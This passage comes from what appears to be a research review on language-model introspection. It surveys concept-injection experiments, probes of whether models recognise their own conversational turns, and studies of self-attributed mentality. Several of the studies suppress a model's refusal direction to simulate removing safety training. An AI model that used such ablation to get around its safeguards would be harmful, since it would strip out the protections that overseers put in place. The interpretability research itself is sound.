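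It isn't obvious how a model could apply this procedure to itself, because unlike Carla, a model reading about her has no place in the order of characters. In Ackerman's game, though, "you" is a character who enters and leaves the room, so the procedure could in principle track what that character knows.

The mechanism that models use to answer questions about beliefs may also not be specific to minds. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found that directions that select a believed colour in small open models can also select an object's colour in a painting, in the past or in an imagined situation. These models seem to have a general way of keeping different versions of the facts separate, including what someone believes, so calling it a dedicated theory-of-mind mechanism would be misleading.

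### Keeping track of one's own part in a conversation

Besides the facts, a participant has to know which words, instructions and actions are its own. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put identical text in the model's own turn, the user's turn or a system message, then compared the activations. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations distinguished the model's own turn from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also report that the message was theirs, and no model without that distinction in its activations could do so.

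For example, when asked who had written a message in its own turn, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77, compared with at most 0.07 for other messages. The researchers then replaced the mark with the one for a user's message in six of the seven models, and all six almost entirely stopped identifying their own turns as theirs. They could still multiply two numbers and report the last number in the message. In some models, the edit also changed which role they took in a guessing game that didn't involve questions about who had written anything.

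The experiment doesn't require the model to have written the text in its turn, so it tests whether a model recognises its assigned role, not whether it remembers producing the words. The mark can also depend heavily on formatting. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removing an empty reasoning block from the model's turn lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10.

A model can confuse another copy's instructions with its own if it receives that copy's internal state directly. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave each of two copies a priority for choosing a delivery service, such as speed or reliability, then let one copy's attention read the other's key-value cache, the intermediate results a network stores for text it has already processed. When both copies' stored results occupied the same token positions, the receiving copy gave its partner's priority as its own in about 49 per cent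 of answers, in both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The partner's instructions included the partner's name, but the receiving copy did about as well as it would have by ignoring which priority belonged to which copy.

Moving the partner's cache in front of the receiver's own context reduced these errors to 5 per cent in Qwen but only to 43 per cent in Llama. When the partner instead sent a signed text message, the receiver never made the mistake. Whether a model attributes information to the right owner therefore depends partly on how the information reaches it. A model can also lose track of the owner and still use the content correctly. The receiver gave the right amount in every answer about a surcharge that only its partner's instructions mentioned.

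*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) comes closer to self-assessment because it examines a model's uncertainty. It reports that a chatbot represents the entropy of its next-word predictions in nearly unrelated directions depending on whether the earlier replies in a conversation were its own or another model's. In both cases the chatbot represents its own uncertainty about the next word, so the result doesn't bear on whether it judges its own uncertainty and another model's in the same way.

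### Claims to have a mind

In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked whether training models not to claim consciousness also weakens their theory of mind. They simulated removing the safety training from three small open models (Llama-3-8B-IT, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Gemma-2-9B-IT) by suppressing a direction in the activations associated with refusing harmful requests, and tested the models before and after.

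The models rated themselves from 0 to 10 on five questions, such as whether they were conscious or had a soul. After the change, these ratings rose by 1.2 points (for being a person) to 2.9 points (for being an agent). Ratings of the minds of chatbots, machines, animals and natural features such as the ocean also rose, by 1.6 to 2.3 points, so the increase was not limited to the models' ratings of themselves.

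Kim and colleagues used three tests of theory of mind. In one, Sarah puts a can of soup in her basket, unaware that it contains broken glass, and the model has to predict that she will pay for it. None of the scores changed significantly:

| Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | +2.38 | 0.485 |
| HI-ToM | −4.17 | 0.063 |
| SimpleToM | +0.75 | 0.752 |

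These results leave open whether theory of mind changed, since the p-value for HI-ToM implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a drop of about 8.6 points to a rise of 0.2. But if claims about having a mind depended on the ability to reason about minds, such large changes in the claims would probably have come with a consistent change in the scores.

The researchers also compared directions inside Llama-3-8B before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. They calculated one direction from the difference between refusing and complying with harmful requests, one from affirming and denying that things such as robots have minds, and one from correct and incorrect answers about characters' mental states. They measured how closely two directions a and b agree by the cosine of the angle between them,

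cos θ = a·b / (|a||b|),

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

Training moved the mind-attribution direction away from the refusal direction by an average of 0.167 across the layers. The change for theory of mind was only 0.001. Statements about the physical properties of the same robots and animals also showed no significant change, so merely mentioning robots didn't cause the effect.

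This comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Kim and colleagues' claim that mind-attribution and theory of mind are mechanistically dissociable. They report how each ability's direction relates to refusal, but not how the two directions relate to each other. The two can overlap substantially even if training moves only one of them relative to the refusal direction. The theory-of-mind direction may also partly reflect whether an answer is correct, regardless of the question's topic. The mind-attribution direction came from questions about chatbots, machines, animals and nature, not from the model's claims about itself.

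Kim and colleagues found that models gave similar answers about their own consciousness and the consciousness of chatbots in general, and suggest this points to some self-referential processing. But Blandfort and Pawar found the same similarity in predictions of behaviour, where a general theory of AI assistants explained it at least as well.

### Testing for a shared mechanism

Claims to have a mind have little bearing on self-assessment. A model that rates its consciousness at 8 instead of 2 is no better able to judge whether it can answer a chemistry question. Its beliefs about the facts matter more because, on the transparency view, a model can report what it believes by reporting what it takes to be true. But this doesn't help it judge whether those beliefs are reliable. For an agent, keeping track of what it has seen, done and been told is more useful, because it must do this before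 it can judge what it is missing.

None of these experiments compares how a model makes the same judgement about itself and about someone else. Steele and colleagues' method could make this comparison if the model also had to complete "I think the cup is". The transparency view predicts that the model would fail at this without the directions for reality, because it reports its belief from its representation of reality. If removing the directions for Anna's belief made it fail, the model would be treating itself as another believer, which would favour the inferential account.

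For knowledge, researchers could train a probe to detect whether Bob knows what is in a box, then test it on whether "you" know. If the probe worked for both, that would suggest a shared representation, but researchers would also need to alter the representation and see whether both judgements changed. If models instead used a separate mechanism to monitor themselves, some edits should change only judgements about "you" and others only judgements about Bob. The edits by Li, Li and colleagues come close to showing the first of these effects, since they stopped models from recognising their own messages. But the other questions that the edited models answered were about numbers, so the results do not show whether judgements about others' beliefs were unaffected.

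Even that experiment would cover only knowledge a model gets from its prompt. To judge whether it can answer a chemistry question, a model may rely on signals from its own attempt to retrieve the answer, and it has no such signals for a teammate. Researchers could test for this difference by altering the activations used by classifiers like those Mammen and colleagues trained to predict an agent's success. If this changed a model's confidence in itself but not its estimate of a teammate, the two judgements would depend on at least partly different information. They might still share the later steps that turn that information into a decision about who should answer.

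## Detecting concepts planted in a model's activations

Altering a model's activations also lets researchers check its reports about itself, because they know what they changed and the prompt doesn't reveal it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted a concept such as bread in a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. He calls this method concept injection.

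### How concept injection works

The procedure for one concept has five steps:

1. Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it starts to answer.
2. He does the same with many other words and subtracts their average. The remaining list of numbers, the concept vector, represents what is particular to bread.
3. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
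4. He asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. On injection trials, he adds the concept vector to the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials, he adds nothing.

If h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, v for the concept vector and α for the strength of the injection, the altered activations are

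h′ = h + αv.

If the strength α is too small, the model doesn't detect the concept, and if it is too large, the model may write almost only about bread or produce nonsense.

On a control trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected no injected thought. When Lindsey injected a vector made from text in capital letters, the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. In the main experiment, another Claude model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed an injection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept.

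These rules follow from Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness, which has four criteria. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must be grounded, which means it would change if the state changed. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training is accurate but not grounded. The third criterion, internality, excludes a model that notices it keeps mentioning bread and infers that someone injected the concept.

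The last criterion is that the model must register the state internally before putting it into words. Lindsey calls this metacognitive representation, and it is close to what Singh and colleagues call self-monitoring. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word is now the most likely one. Asking whether it detects an injected thought is a better test, because a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes". Lindsey still regards his evidence for this criterion as indirect.

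### How often Claude models noticed

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from the Claude 3 family to Opus 4.1. At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of injection trials. The others succeeded less often, and the more capable of them were not consistently better. These models gave no false positives in 100 control trials. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to refuse less often did claim injections that hadn't happened. Models that had not yet been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, succeeded no more often than they gave false positives.

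Lindsey stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Opus 4.1 often denied an injection that was clearly affecting it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It also seemed to need to be told about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

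In another of the paper's experiments, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked either what word it was thinking about or what the sentence said. All the models could do both better than chance, so the injected concept hadn't simply replaced the text. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since networks hold the words of a text and more abstract ideas in different layers.

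In another experiment, he inserted a random word such as "bread" into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting the concept of bread only after the word had appeared, had no comparable effect. The model apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether it had intended the word. Injection worked best at an earlier layer than in the first experiment, so the two results probably depend on different mechanisms.

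Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations came to resemble the concept vector for aquariums, but less so when he told them not to think about aquariums. This shows some control over internal states, but he points out that such control may not require awareness of them.

### Why theory of mind is not enough

Until the reply begins, the text is the same on injection and control trials. An observer who has only the text can't tell them apart, and neither can a model that judges itself only from the text. Whatever rule it follows, it will claim an injection equally often in both cases:

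P(yes | injection) = P(yes | no injection).

Better theory of mind wouldn't help a model detect an injected thought. It might understand perfectly why a researcher would inject one and how another model would react, and still not know whether it had received one on a given trial. If Opus 4.1 had claimed an injection on a random 20 per cent of trials, the probability of no false positives in 100 control trials would have been 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion.

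Running a second copy of the model would help an observer in Binder and colleagues' experiment, but not in this one, because a copy without the injection would behave as it does on any control trial. The design therefore meets Song and colleagues' requirement of privileged access more clearly than tests of self-prediction do. An observer who could read the activations might well detect the injection, but only by using internal information that outsiders normally lack.

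This argument applies only until the injection affects the text. In one trial with the concept "amphitheaters", the model first denied an injection, then wrote that its mental state felt like its typical amphitheaters. It called this odd and changed its answer. Anyone reading the reply could also have concluded that there was an injection. Such cases don't count as successes, because the model has to claim an injection before mentioning the concept.

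### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Researchers outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's activations, so they have repeated the experiment with open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest with 821 concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, mainly studied Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B. The table includes Lindsey's result for comparison:

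| Model | Claimed an injection | Claimed it and named the concept | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before post-training | about 40% | – | 42.3% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each measure and leave out incoherent replies. Those for the two post-trained versions of Gemma come from a fairly weak injection. At twice that strength, the ordinary version claimed an injection about 39 per cent of the time.

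An injection might just make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions whose answer was no. Lederman and Mahowald used questions much closer to the original. They asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself, so those answers weren't evidence about itself in particular. Even at one of the better settings, it said yes to the question about hands 29 per cent of the time and to the one about the cow 16.3 per cent of the time. But it reported an injection of its own more often than either, so a bias towards yes doesn't explain the whole effect.

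When Qwen noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were generally more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect near misses, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald therefore think that models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On their account, a model names the right concept only because the injection also makes it more likely to say that word.

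Three further experiments support this account to different degrees. In one, the researchers explained the experiment to the model and made it appear to have replied "Bread." instead of "Ok." When they also injected the same concept, the fake reply helped Qwen name the concept (by up to 17.7 percentage points) more than it helped Qwen notice the injection (by up to 11.4). Without an injection, the fake reply never led to a false positive, so the models weren't simply reacting to strange text.

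In the next experiment, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen noticed the injection almost as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, as we would expect if continued injection was making it say the word. However, the drop occurred only when they injected at layer 50 or later. At layers 20 to 40, where the evidence that Qwen was reporting on itself was generally better, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often it mentioned the concept. The experiment therefore doesn't settle what Qwen knew about the injected concept at those layers.

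The last experiment measured when the guesses appeared in the reply. Wrong guesses came about 12 words in, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. Qwen seems to have guessed "apple" early unless the injection gradually pushed it towards the right word.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more sensitivity to content. They injected one of nine concepts early in a conversation and stopped the injection before the model replied. The model's output probabilities carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept it was, out of the roughly 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify it perfectly. But Lederman and Mahowald object that lingering effects of the injection could raise the probability of the right word without the model recognising anything.

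### How a model detects an injection

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside Gemma by studying its features, which are recurring patterns of activity that researchers can extract from a network and measure separately. They found two kinds of feature that affect whether Gemma claims that a concept has been injected.

Gate features push Gemma towards answering "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and become less active when an injection pushes the activations far in either direction. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, suppress the gate features. Each evidence carrier responds to pushes in particular directions. Some respond to a specific subject, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, and others to general features of text, such as interjections. So an injection of "granite" activates some evidence carriers,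 which suppress the gate features and allow Gemma to answer "Yes".

To test this account, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but set the most important gates back to their normal activity. Gemma claimed an injection only 10.1 per cent of the time, down from 39.5 per cent. When they injected nothing but set the gates to the activity an injection would have caused, Gemma claimed an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Altering the features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had almost no effect.

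They also tested whether some concept vectors point in a direction that means "yes". Suppose Gemma reported an injection whenever w·v was large enough, where w is that direction and v is the injected vector. For two concepts with vectors a and b, w·(a − b) and w·(b − a) have opposite signs, so at most one of the two differences could trigger a report. But both did for 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts. One direction accounts for part of the effect, but the mechanism must be more complicated.

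Post-training seems to create this ability. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B have released versions from each stage of its training. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone didn't produce it. None of this training involved injections, so the mechanism presumably developed for some other purpose.

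Post-training may also teach models not to report what they detect. Gemma claimed to detect injections more often after Macar and colleagues suppressed the direction associated with refusals (see table), possibly because models learn to deny having thoughts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of detection in a model's middle layers that faded before the final layers. Telling the model how such introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent. Success rates from ordinary prompts may therefore greatly underestimate what models can detect.

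### Injections and strange prompts

Singh and colleagues argue that Lindsey's experiment doesn't show what the models are detecting. On every injection trial, someone has changed the model's activations, and the model's internal state is also unusual. A model that could detect only the unusual state would get the same score.

To separate them, they added trials with no injection, in which a "gaslight" prompt pushed the model towards a concept with lines such as "You are obsessed with" the concept. When the models could choose only between an injection and nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result but also described many of the gaslight trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection on 48.5 per cent of gaslight trials and only 10.9 per cent of trials with a real injection.

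Singh and colleagues then let the models answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. These are Llama-3.1-70B's answers for one wording of the question:

| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "injection" | Model answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

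The model claimed an injection more often after a real one, but mostly because it was more likely to claim that something had happened at all. When it claimed that something had happened, it chose "injection" 52 per cent of the time after an injection and 38 per cent of the time after a manipulated prompt. The results varied widely between concepts. With the other wording, the model did no better than chance.

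This is good evidence that these models couldn't identify the cause of what they detected. But Llama answered "nothing" on more than half of the gaslight trials, although the prompt contained repeated instructions to be obsessed with something. It could have recognised those trials by reading the prompt, without introspection. So it failed partly because it read the prompt poorly, and a model that read better might pass the test without being any better at introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that models could probably learn to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

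The layers they used may also have made the task harder. They chose the setting at which each model detected injections best, which for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. Lindsey's best layer was two-thirds of the way through the network, and Macar and colleagues injected at layer 37 of 62. A vector added at layer 2 passes through almost the whole network, much as a prompt does, so its effects may be more like a prompt's.

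Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, because only Anthropic has access to their activations. It is therefore unknown whether Opus 4.1 would have made the same mistakes.

### Tests that the input gives away

Some other tests of introspection don't require access to internal states. For example, a simple classifier could match the model's performance on the sentence-sorting test by Ji-An and colleagues. Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. One prompt asserts that George Auriol worked in London, when the right answer is Paris. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly each answer was present in the model's hidden states and sorted the measurements into three groups. After seeing some examples, the model had to assign a new case to one of the groups.

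Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the input codes for only the two competing answers, here "Paris" and "London". Without the rest of the prompt, it had no way to detect the conflict. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier judged the strength of the true answer correctly 55 per cent of the time and that of the false answer 48 per cent of the time, compared with 48 and 42 per cent for the model itself. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on 450 examples, while the model was given only 30. The result shows that the input contains enough information to do the task, but not that the model did it that way.

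Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their hidden states. They based the experiment on neurofeedback, in which people see a score calculated from their brain activity and learn to raise it. But a model could raise the score for morally good sentences by writing a kind sentence, without controlling anything except its output.

To prevent this, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) had the model write the same sentence 50 times in each session. After each turn, a probe estimated the probability p that the sentence was, for example, positive rather than negative, and the model received a score of 100p, rounded down. The model was never told what the score measured. A second version subtracted this score from 100, and a third gave random scores. A model that could control the relevant activations should have raised p in the first version and lowered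 it in the second.

In the main results for positive and negative sentences, p rose in all three versions, even when the scores were random. Across four Llama and Qwen models, three datasets and five layers, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models didn't reliably control these states.

Their result doesn't contradict Lindsey's aquarium experiment, in which the model was told what to think about. It also has little bearing on whether models can detect an injection. To raise the score, a model would have to vary its activations while writing the same words, work out which variations helped, and repeat them. It could fail at any of these steps and still be able to notice an unusual state.

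### Representations a model can put into words

A model may be able to report only some of its internal states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) investigated which ones in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that only a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning, while the rest stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example that people can describe planning a shopping trip, but not how their brains adjust their posture.

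*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool Gurnee and colleagues built to find the concepts a model is ready to express. The tool measures how much each activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. It is named after the Jacobian, a table of such effects. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates the reportable representations in a band of middle layers.

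This helps explain how a model can name an injected concept. If the vector for bread is among the representations that the model can express, the model may output "bread" without first recognising that the concept is active. Macar and colleagues found a related pattern in Gemma: the more a concept vector resembled those of easily detected concepts, the more directly it tended to promote the matching word (a rank correlation of 0.605). But the Jacobian lens measures only how ready the model is to output "bread", not whether it notices that the concept doesn't belong there.

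Naming and noticing both concern a state that researchers planted, but Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report states that occur in normal use. Some large models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Geiping's models learned to answer questions such as which expert a given layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". With 256 experts, a random guess would be right 0.4 per cent of the time, and a reader of the transcript has no obvious way to do better. He compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection partly because others can check the answers. The results show that a model can learn to report such states, but not that models do so without this training.

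### Whether noticing something unusual is introspection

A model that correctly reports an unusual state because of that state has introspected by Comșa and Shanahan's definition, even if it then guesses that the planted concept is "apple". It also has the privileged access that Song and colleagues require, despite not knowing which concept was planted. Similarly, a woman who feels ill but can't tell whether she has flu or food poisoning still knows something about her own condition.

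Singh and colleagues would ask whether any part of the model represents its state as unusual, or whether the model only follows something like their threshold rule. The size of the activations alone doesn't seem to explain these results. Lindsey found that random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 detected them on only 9 of 100 trials. Gemma's gates also respond to a wide variety of injections, as they should if they represent "something is unusual".

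But many of the gate features are also active around negative answers in ordinary text, so they may represent "the answer is no" rather than "my processing is normal". Singh and colleagues' criteria for a monitor suggest checking whether the same features respond to a mistake or a contradiction, and whether they lead the model to hedge.

The gaslight trials are weaker evidence against self-monitoring than they appear. A model that monitored its own processing might correctly detect that it was unusual after a prompt told the model to be obsessed with bread, and be wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues similarly say that a real monitor could represent a state without identifying its source.

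A model has to interpret what it detects to get from "something is unusual" to "you injected a thought", and theory of mind could help it do so. Lindsey's prompt describes what the researcher can do and wants to know, which gives the model a ready explanation for anything odd. If the model has only a vague signal, it may attribute that signal to an injected thought even when the real cause is a strange prompt.
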